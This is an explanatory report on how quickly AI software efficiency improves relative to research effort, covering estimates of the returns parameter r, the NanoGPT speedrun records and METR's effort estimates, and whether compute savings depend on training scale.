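
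Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is the same r as before, because with λ at 1, each unit of effort adds a constant amount to A^β. Once A is far above its starting level, A^β is therefore roughly proportional to cumulative effort, and A is roughly proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, which equals r.

In the report's toy example, AI systems write papers that make software more efficient. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second takes 3, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. That makes β about 0.58 and r about 1.7. If each doubling instead took three times as many papers as the one before, r would be about 0.63. Every paper takes the same effort, but the percentage gain from one paper shrinks as software improves.

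### Two ways to measure a saving in compute

The more direct method is to fix a score on some test and track the compute that models need to reach it. OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that the training compute needed for a given accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

Few models get exactly the same score, so the results can be very noisy. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in a February 2026 newsletter. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a rival company's model, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about 240 million-fold in a year.

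The alternative is to fit a model of performance and treat efficiency as the part that compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists calculate TFP. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Estimate how performance rises with training compute when methods stay the same.
2. Work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a newer model.
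3. Divide that by the compute the newer model actually used.

If the old methods would have needed 12 units of compute and the newer model used 4, efficiency has tripled. Researchers multiply efficiency by actual compute to get effective compute, which is 12 units in this case.

In practice, researchers fit many models at once, which requires further assumptions. Anson Ho, who wrote the newsletter, had earlier co-written the best-known estimate for language models. It assumed that efficiency grows exponentially and is the same at every company on a given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, objected that companies differ and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The assumption of exponential growth also matters for the choice of unit, because a fit that assumes a constant percentage rate can't show whether percentage gains are slowing.

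As with TFP, the residual includes more than its name suggests. Better training data raises performance without adding compute, so it counts as algorithmic efficiency. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is counted the same way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. This appears to be a 33-fold gain in efficiency only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

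Data can distort r as well as A. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and the resulting gains raise A. If research effort, I, is measured as the number of researchers, it excludes this spending, so the estimate of r is too high.

The two methods can give different estimates for the same field. For image recognition, OpenAI's fixed-score figure equals a 1.7-fold gain a year, while a statistical model from Epoch AI gives a doubling every 9 months, or 2.5-fold a year. The periods differ slightly, but both begin in 2012. Erdil and colleagues find neither method completely satisfactory, but consider both better than having no estimate.

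### How fast has algorithmic efficiency grown?

Most published rates for language models concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result in pretraining fell by a factor of three each year. Several estimates followed in 2025, from Scher, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and from another team that included Ho. In 2026 Epoch AI collected these figures and added a best guess for all training.

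| Estimate | Covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Cunningham and colleagues give the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues as 3.5× and say it covers the whole training process. Epoch AI classes it as mostly a pretraining estimate because companies publish so little about the compute they use after pretraining.

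The ranges are so wide that they nearly all overlap. The 2024 range was once much narrower. Forethought quotes a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. The wider range in the table comes from updated data.

The increase from 3× to 10× doesn't show that progress has sped up, because the later figure also covers post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a model into a useful assistant or teach it to reason step by step. The AI company Anthropic has informally put efficiency gains in post-training at 3× a year, without explaining how it got the number. If gains in pretraining and post-training multiply, 3× in each would give 9× overall, close to Epoch AI's best guess.

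Ho is uneasy about what a 10× yearly rise in efficiency implies. At that rate, efficiency should have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. The newsletter suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and some from methods that save more compute at larger scales.

Other estimates are lower or higher. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5× a year. According to an informal analysis that Forethought cites, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen about tenfold a year since late 2021. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of that drop.

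### Estimated returns by type of software

Estimating r requires comparing the growth rate of efficiency with the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues did this for four kinds of software besides chess. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on each subject.

| Software | What becomes more efficient | Doubling time | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
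| Computer vision | training | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | use of experience | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | running | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | running | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Fast progress doesn't necessarily mean high returns. Efficiency doubled about eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming, but r is only about a third higher because research effort also grew much faster in computer vision. The paper's figures imply that the number of authors grew by nearly 90% a year in computer vision and by less than 8% in linear programming.

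Each estimate of r uses a single number for progress, the average growth rate over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues started from very broad assumptions, under which r had a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 38, and updated them on that number. This narrows r considerably, but one growth rate isn't enough to test whether the Jones equation fits or to separate λ from β. The median λ is above 1 in all four cases, which would mean that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, but the ranges also include values well below 1.

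The highest value, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues took another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law to get a rate of improvement for software.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, notes that the four cases also measure different things. The number of AI researchers a fixed stock of computers could run depends on how efficiently AI systems run. The figure for computer vision instead measures how efficiently they are trained, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures how much experience they need. An r above 1 in those fields therefore doesn't directly imply that AI research would accelerate.

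Forethought also roughly estimates r for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4. From all the evidence, Forethought's best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. Forethought lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of computers stops growing, because researchers could then run fewer new experiments.

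### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) replaces this range with a median of 1.2 and bounds of 0.4 and 3.6. It starts from the estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
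| Post-training adds further gains (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Most of these adjustments are informed guesses, so the median of 1.2 is much less certain than the calculation makes it look.

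The first adjustment changes the scale on which A is measured. In this paper, software "doubles" when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system improves by an equally useful amount. Forethought estimates that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two such doublings. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The adjustment replaces A with a power of A, so r rises in proportion to the exponent.

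The 9/16 in the adjustment for hardware is the ratio of two doubling times measured for image recognition. OpenAI measured its doubling time of 16 months at a fixed score, so it leaves out techniques that help only on larger computers, while Epoch AI's 9 months includes them. Forethought attributes the whole gap to this difference, although the two studies also used different methods and covered different periods.

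### The 2026 calibration

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a simpler estimate for language models. They divided the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a method that is exact only when both growth rates are steady. For efficiency, they used the 2024 figure of 3× a year.

Research effort is harder to measure because AI research uses computers as well as people. The estimate combines three inputs: staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with research. The growth rate of effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each one's share of research spending. Spending shares are used as weights because a company trying to get the most from its budget will spend until an extra dollar on any input buys the same amount of research. An input's share of spending then shows how much total effort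 rises when the company uses 1% more of it.

Bloom and colleagues could divide spending by wages, but doing the same for AI would miss most of the growth in compute, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not.

The number of staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3. Cunningham and colleagues round both to 3 and leave out the compute for AI assistants, which was probably small until recently. If efficiency and effort both triple every year,

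r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The logarithms convert yearly multiples into continuous growth rates. The spending shares are mostly unknown, but they hardly affect the estimate because both inputs grow at about the same rate. Even if staff only doubled each year and made up a third of spending, effort would grow 2.8-fold a year and r would be about 1.07.

The omitted input could matter more in the future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such systems took 10% of research spending and their compute grew 100-fold in a year, total effort would grow by a factor of about 4.3, and r would fall to about 0.76 unless efficiency also grew faster.

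The periods also don't match, because the efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023 while the staff figures begin in 2022 or 2023. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier years, r was above 1.

### What does an r of 1 mean?

The value of r depends on both β and λ. If λ and r are both 1, β is also 1, so each unit of research effort adds the same absolute amount to efficiency. If a team doubles efficiency from 1 to 2 in its first year, the same team will raise it to 3 in the second year and 4 in the third. The compute needed for a fixed result falls by 50%, then 33%, then 25%. Efficiency still triples every year in the real data because research effort triples too.

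This reading depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 because researchers duplicate much of one another's work, an r of 1 implies a β of 0.5. The absolute gains from a fixed team would then grow over time, although its percentage gains would still shrink.

The calibration is much more sensitive to the measured growth in efficiency. The table keeps growth in research effort at 3× a year and λ at 1.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | β | Effort for the next doubling, relative to the last |
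|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 1.58 | 3 times |
| 3× | 1 | 1 | 2 times |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 0.88 | 1.8 times |
| 10× | 2.1 | 0.48 | 1.4 times |
| 50× | 3.6 | 0.28 | 1.2 times |

The first and last rows are the ends of Epoch AI's 80% range for all training. Within that range, absolute gains from a fixed research effort could be shrinking, constant or growing.

Epoch AI expects that replacing 3× with 10× would raise estimates of r several-fold. In this calculation, the change only about doubles r, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Even doubling r may be too much. The 10× figure includes post-training and may reflect a recent acceleration, so it should be compared with research effort on the same activities in the same years. Some of the gain may also have come from training models with more compute, so crediting all of it to researchers could overstate r.

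The calibration's r of 1 and Forethought's median of 1.2 measure different things, but two of the differences happen to cancel out. Forethought's r covers thinking alone, with compute for experiments held constant. Its model gives the two inputs equal weight, so an r of 1.2 for thinking alone is equivalent to 2.4 for both together. But Forethought also counts one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Converting to training efficiency halves 2.4 to 1.2, which is close to 1 given the uncertainty. Whether progress would accelerate depends not only on r but also on how much research effort increases as AI improves.

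### One measure, one exponent and savings that multiply

All these estimates treat AI software as having a single efficiency, A. This simplification worked fairly well for early image recognition, where OpenAI found that efficiency doubled at almost the same rate for training (every 16 months) and for running the systems (every 15 months). Erdil and colleagues warn that a single efficiency often won't work. The compute needed to pass a narrow test can fall sharply while the compute needed to pass a broader one hardly changes, and some methods save more compute on large problems than on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to give training and running separate efficiencies, where progress in each can help the other.

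The estimates also assume that β stays the same as A rises. No one can check this assumption with a single average growth rate. Forethought's later paper lets r decline as software approaches its limits. Cunningham and colleagues keep r constant in their calculation, but they don't expect steady growth to continue if AI begins to speed up its own development.

The percentage unit works most naturally when savings multiply. If one method halves the compute needed and another halves what is left, efficiency rises fourfold, regardless of their order. Forethought argues that gains from better training algorithms multiply with gains from post-training and from methods that make models run faster, and suggests that counting them all could raise r by up to a factor of two. But if two methods remove the same waste, the efficiency gain from using both is smaller than the product of their separate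 gains.

Efficiency gains also fail to multiply when they apply to different parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. Suppose each takes 50 hours, and researchers repeatedly halve the time for one of them. The total falls from 100 hours to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. Each halving doubles the efficiency of that process but raises the efficiency of the whole by only 33%, then 20%, then 11%. An r estimated while people were improving both processes would therefore be too high for AI systems that could improve only one.

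## Does each further percentage of compute saved cost the same research effort?

Researchers who estimate r for a whole field infer how fast research gets harder from average growth rates. A more direct test would follow one task for years and record how much work each 1% saving took. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, comes closest to this.

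Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed stream of web text to bring a model's loss down to 3.28. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Contestants can change almost anything else about the model and its training. The code for each record is public, so the next contestant can start from it and the savings accumulate.

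The contest measures training time rather than compute, but *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the two have fallen by almost the same factor. Over the whole contest, changes other than doing fewer calculations have sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1. Training speed is therefore a good proxy for algorithmic efficiency, A.

### From 45 minutes to under a minute and a half

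The contest began in May 2024 with a training time of 45 minutes. Thirty-six contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Cunningham and Shetty describe several of the steps, which differ greatly in size.

| Date | Change | Minutes before and after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's weights | 31.4 → 24.9 | 21% |
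| October 2024 | Several known techniques at once | 22.3 → 15.2 | 32% |
| October 2024 | Newer version of a standard software library | 13.1 → 12.0 | 8% |
| November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, an idea from image processing | 7.8 → 7.2 | 8% |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a newly released software tool | 7.2 → 5.03 | 30% |
| January 2025 | One constant lowered from 30 to 15 | 3.57 → 3.4 | 5% |
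| August 2025 | Sparse attention gate | 2.817 → 2.812 | 0.2% |

Unlike a rung of the quality ladder, a record isn't a fixed percentage step. The average saving also shrank, from about 14% for the first 18 improvements to about 1.3% for those from early 2025 onwards.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records by where their ideas came from. It counted an idea as imported if contributors took it directly from a paper or software library, adapted if they changed it substantially, and invented if it originated in the contest. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for 3-fold and invented ideas for 1.6-fold.

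The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth by October, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. We can't tell from the dates alone whether better ideas appeared that summer or more people started looking for them.

### How METR estimated the effort

In July 2026, METR published an estimate of the human effort behind the records, which by then numbered 82. It interviewed two prolific contributors about how long they had spent on six of their records.

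| Record | Time saved | Hours reported | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

For the other records, METR had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 read each code change and the discussion around it, then estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1% saved. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. The result is about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The correction factor could plausibly be from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of 11 to 26 hours per 1%.

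METR's main finding is that neither the average percentage saved per record nor the estimated hours per record rose or fell noticeably from January 2025 onward. A 1% saving therefore took about the same effort when training lasted three minutes as when it lasted one and a half.

The record sizes in this finding are more reliable than the hours, because anyone can check the sizes, while the hours are largely guesses. For individual records, the model's estimates of the hours agreed only weakly with what contributors reported. The contributor behind record 46, for example, remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the model estimated about 7 from the small change to the code.

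The model's estimates are also almost unrelated to a record's size or its place in the sequence. METR told the model that later records involve more complicated code and take longer to develop, so the instructions don't explain the lack of a trend. But the estimates would also show no trend if the model couldn't distinguish hard records from easy ones.

Contributors may also have kept the size of records steady by choosing when to submit. They need repeated runs to show that they reached the target loss, so a tiny improvement is hardly worth submitting by itself. If ideas were getting smaller, people could combine several into one record. The average record would then stay the same size but take more work, and we could detect the extra work only with accurate data on hours.

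### What constant effort would imply

METR uses the Jones equation with λ set to 1, so the hours needed for a 1% saving grow in proportion to A^β. Training speed roughly doubled over the period, so hours per 1% should have risen by a factor of 2^β. If they didn't rise, β is about 0 and r is too large to estimate.

Field-wide estimates of r are close to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most recent, 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If λ is 1, an r of 1.07 implies that the research effort needed to save a further 1% of compute should have risen about 1.9-fold while speed doubled. Even an r of 2.52 implies a rise of about a third.

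The gap greatly affects forecasts. If research is fully automated, the stock of computers is fixed and λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the rate of progress when β is 0, but raises it by only about 5% when r is 1.07.

Chan and colleagues also suspect that the field-wide figures include gains that only rising compute made possible. Removing those gains would lower the figures and widen the gap. The speedrun avoids this problem because the chips never change.

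### One doubling is a short window

A single doubling of speed provides little data for estimating β. In METR's figures, the typical record took 13 hours before the correction, give or take 8. With 64 records and that much scatter, the change in effort from the first to the last is uncertain by about 7 hours in either direction. Effort could have risen from 9.5 to 16.5 hours per record without being distinguishable from noise. That would imply a β of about 0.8 and an r of about 1.25, well inside the field-wide range. This rough calculation assumes the model's guesses are unbiased, so the real uncertainty is larger.

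Extending the window backwards reverses the result. METR estimates that each 1% saved before about record 19 cost only $200, less than a tenth of the later cost. By its figures, a fifth of all the effort produced the first 14-fold speedup, and the other four-fifths raised it to 33-fold. With λ at 1, the increase in A^β should be proportional to cumulative effort, so

(14.3^β − 1) / (33^β − 1) = 0.2

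which gives a β of about 1.9 and an r of about 0.5. The same contest can therefore imply either sharply diminishing returns or none, depending on whether the calculation starts in May 2024 or January 2025.

The apple-picking model predicts a straight line between cumulative effort and the logarithm of training time. The data roughly fit this prediction after record 19, but the sharp bend means they don't fit it over the whole contest.

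### Who paid for the imported ideas?

The early savings seem to have taken little effort partly because other people had already done the research. One contributor cut training time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention. METR counts the hours the switch took but not the hours other engineers spent building the tool.

Including that work could remove the bend. The 14-fold speedup is equivalent to about 265 successive savings of 1%. At 16 hours each, they would have taken about 4,200 hours, compared with the roughly 330 implied by METR's figures. The difference is about two years of full-time work for one person. The researchers who developed the borrowed techniques could easily have spent that long on them, but their work also benefited everyone else who trains language models, so it is unclear how much of their time to count toward the speedrun.

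Contributors kept borrowing from outside research after January 2025. METR describes the later contributions as mostly original, but it classified only a third of them as invented, so the description holds only if adapted ideas count as original. Three of the six records discussed in the interviews drew on outside papers. If the amount of outside research available to borrow grew quickly, as it probably did, contributors could keep finding 1% savings in 16 hours even though the field was putting more and more effort into each one. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the speedrun with a field-wide r near 1, because the field-wide estimates include the growth in outside research effort, which the speedrun benefits from but doesn't count.

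METR also finds that an invented idea takes about eight times as much effort per 1% of compute saved as an imported one. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because METR told the AI model that inventions require more exploration.

### Failed attempts and better tools

Most research time goes into ideas that don't work. One contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours behind record 34 on failed ideas. Record 58 took about three days of trying some 30 ideas, one of which worked. The interviews include this time, but the AI model's estimates of it are only guesses based on the finished code.

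METR leaves out some effort. One interviewee estimated spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, in addition to working on particular records. At METR's corrected average of about 20 hours per record, that person's 18 records would have taken about 370 hours, so including the background work would more than double the total.

The figures also exclude people who tried to set a record and never did. METR is somewhat reassured that the top 10 of 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup, but all 38 set at least one record, so we can't tell from them how many others gave up.

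*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) illustrates what such attempts involve. Three Yale students tried about two dozen variations on the code, most of which made training slower or the model worse. The one that succeeded changed about 15 lines and cut the record by 0.7%, from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. If it had failed too, METR's method would have counted none of their work. The students found that a replacement for an existing component had to outperform one that had been carefully tuned for months, whereas an addition only had to improve on the code without it. This suggests that some kinds of improvement get harder as the code matures.

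However, missing hours don't necessarily change β. If the true effort was always three times the estimate, a 1% saving would take 48 hours instead of 16, but β would still be about 0. The missing hours would hide rising difficulty only if their share of the total grew, as it would if failures became more common. No one has measured whether failures became more common.

Even with perfect data on hours, better tools could hide rising difficulty. The two interviewees did not think finding improvements had become quicker. Their equipment and intuition had improved, but the remaining ideas had become scarcer, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In the Jones equation, this is a rising θ and a positive β. To hide a β of 1, an hour of work would have had to become twice as productive in about 15 months. This is possible, as METR mentions researchers' own estimates that AI makes them two to four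 times as productive, though it urges caution about such reports. A shorter training run also lets people test more ideas on the same chips, but one interviewee said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck.

These problems make METR's result weak evidence that β is exactly 0. It is somewhat better evidence that the research effort needed for each further percentage saving did not rise steeply over one doubling, on a task people had already optimised heavily.

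The field-wide estimates could also exaggerate how fast difficulty rises. They use the growth in all staff and compute at leading AI companies, but some of that growth went into new products and abilities rather than training efficiency. If effort on efficiency alone grew more slowly, the field-wide r would be higher and closer to METR's result.

### What a better dataset would record

To settle the question, contributors and people who never set a record would have to log their hours as they work, including hours spent on abandoned ideas. They would also have to note where each idea came from and which AI tools they used.

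Timing would also need more care. When *Modded-NanoGPT* re-timed record 21 after changes to the rules and software, the time rose by 2.8%, from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes. That is as large as the combined improvement from two typical recent records. Records 22 to 25 probably missed the target loss narrowly, but the organisers let them stand.

Experiments with AI agents partly solve this problem, because software can log every attempt. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. They used about 14,000 chip-hours to lower the best result from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a saving of 2%. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* extends this work to 153 agent sessions with 18 models.

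But an AI agent's costs are a poor guide to a person's. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve record 78. The best two saved about 1.5% and 1%. At the rate METR estimated for people, the same spending would have saved about 4%. For the newer models, each doubling of spending added a roughly similar gain, so each further percent cost more than the one before.

Researchers could still use agents to help separate rising difficulty from better tools, by starting the same agent from several records and comparing how much effort a 1% saving takes from each. The tools would be identical, so any difference would come from the state of the code. METR tried starting agents from record 12, when training took five minutes, but found that the models already knew some of the later improvements. One wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with the change that had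 set record 14. The comparison would need a model trained before those records existed, or a new contest whose solutions are not yet in any model's training data.

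## Is a compute saving the same percentage at every scale?

Anyone who estimates progress for the whole field has to ask whether a change that saves 5% of the compute in a one-minute training run would also save 5% in a run that lasts for months. If the percentage varies with scale, the same innovation counts as more ideas at one scale than at another. NanoGPT contestants don't face this problem because they all train models of about the same size.

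### One change, many percentages

Even the best model can't predict text perfectly, so part of its loss is unavoidable. The rest usually falls as a power of training compute, T, a relationship that researchers call a scaling curve. Suppose the avoidable loss is T^(−0.06) with an old method and T^(−0.09) with a new one, where T is measured in multiples of some small training run. To match the old method's loss at T, the new method needs an amount of compute T′ for which

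T′^(−0.09) = T^(−0.06), and therefore T′ = T^(2/3)

| Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

Every row uses the same new method, but its efficiency gain is zero in the first row, one doubling in the second and 6.6 doublings in the last.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes an innovation by a function instead of a single number. For each amount of compute, the function gives the factor by which the innovation reduces the compute needed. In this example, the factor is T^(1/3). If the function is constant, the innovation shifts the scaling curve sideways on a graph with logarithmic axes. In this example, the innovation also makes the curve steeper.

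Most published growth rates assume that a compute saving is the same percentage at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of one of the field-wide estimates, states this assumption and leaves testing it to future work.

### Which innovations depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They began with a tiny transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single component made more than a twofold difference. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency 1.44-fold, for example, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved it by less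 than 5%.

The gains also did not multiply, as they would need to for percentages to be a natural unit for software. If their separate gains had multiplied, four of the changes would together have improved efficiency 3.43-fold, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. The suggested explanation is that an old component fits badly into a modern model, much as a Model T engine would in a modern car, so reversing one change alone exaggerates that change's importance.

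They also trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared the slopes of the scaling curves. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for one with components from around 2017, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope. The exponent for an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, was 0.067. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16.

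The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. A 2020 rule, named after its lead author Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into a larger model. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and text should grow equally. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the saving from this correction falls from about 60% of the compute at 10^16 calculations to almost nothing at 10^19, then rises to about 86% at 10^23.

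They then extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 calculations, their figure for the largest training runs of 2025. At that size, modern methods are 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10. These two changes make up 91% of the total gain in logarithms, and therefore 91% of the research output when it is counted in equal percentage improvements.

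For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a 6,930-fold gain at the frontier, or 2.23× a year, and 89% of it came from scale-dependent changes. In a follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach puts the gain over the same years at only 155-fold for runs of 10^18 calculations, or 1.58× a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the difference as about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier.

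Even at the frontier, the growth rate depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with ever more compute. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because their scaling curves diverge, while its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at a factor of two. An analyst would therefore report rapid exponential progress relative to the LSTM and none relative to the simpler transformer, although the company has discovered nothing.

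### How far can tiny experiments be trusted?

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 calculations, so the results at the frontier depend on extending the curves by more than five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in slope greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis starts from a lower central estimate of 3,360-fold. When they varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

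The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap. Earlier evidence was mixed. One study of speech models found a steeper curve for transformers, while a comparison that included a hybrid of the two designs found little difference.

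Other innovations could move the result in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model is used for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 calculations and another of 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. If that is right, scale-dependent changes account for even more of the total.

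Some savings shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's weights during training. The fastest group, which includes the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT contest, was 1.4 times as fast as the standard choice for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. That is a compute saving of 29% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger one. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that larger models may do some of the optimizer's work themselves as they learn, and that the advantage could eventually fall to zero.

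The finding that savings vary with scale seems secure because it doesn't depend on the LSTM comparison alone. The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain.

### How much of the saving comes from better data?

Measured efficiency also rises when companies train on better text, and this gain may depend on scale too. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's February 2026 review finds the case fairly persuasive. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models'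 outputs still found very fast progress, so Epoch AI is not sure that better data can account for all of it.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, directly separates the effects of better data and better model recipes. It took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. The largest runs used 10^19 calculations, and the experiment measured results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold.

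The post describes this as 3.24 times as much gain from data, which is the ratio of the two factors. In the percentage unit, data contributed 3.6 doublings and the recipe 1.9, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the progress. This split is approximate because the two gains overlap. Multiplying them gives a gain of about 44-fold, but the 2025 recipe and text together were only about 15 times as efficient as their 2019 counterparts.

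The percentage saved could be quite different at the frontier. A large model has more capacity to spare for bad text than a small one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites research claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Better training recipes have often made large runs possible, for example by stopping training from breaking down, rather than reduced the compute they need. A comparison at a fixed small size doesn't measure that benefit.

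Gundlach is sceptical that data explains most of the progress. A modern replication of the smallest GPT-2 model needed roughly a tenth of the text that the original probably used, and a replication of the largest needed between a quarter and a third. Part of this saving came from not repeating text many times and from choosing a better amount of text for each model. Gundlach guesses that higher quality alone accounted for a factor of two to four.

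### What scale does to r

With research effort growing 3× a year, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the two rates they quote imply these returns to research:

small scale: r = ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.37

frontier: r = ln 2.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.83

If λ is 1, β is about 2.7 at small scale and 1.2 at the frontier. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 6.5 times as much research as the last in small runs and 2.3 times as much in the largest. Using the 2.23× that Gundlach and colleagues report for the frontier would lower r there to 0.73.

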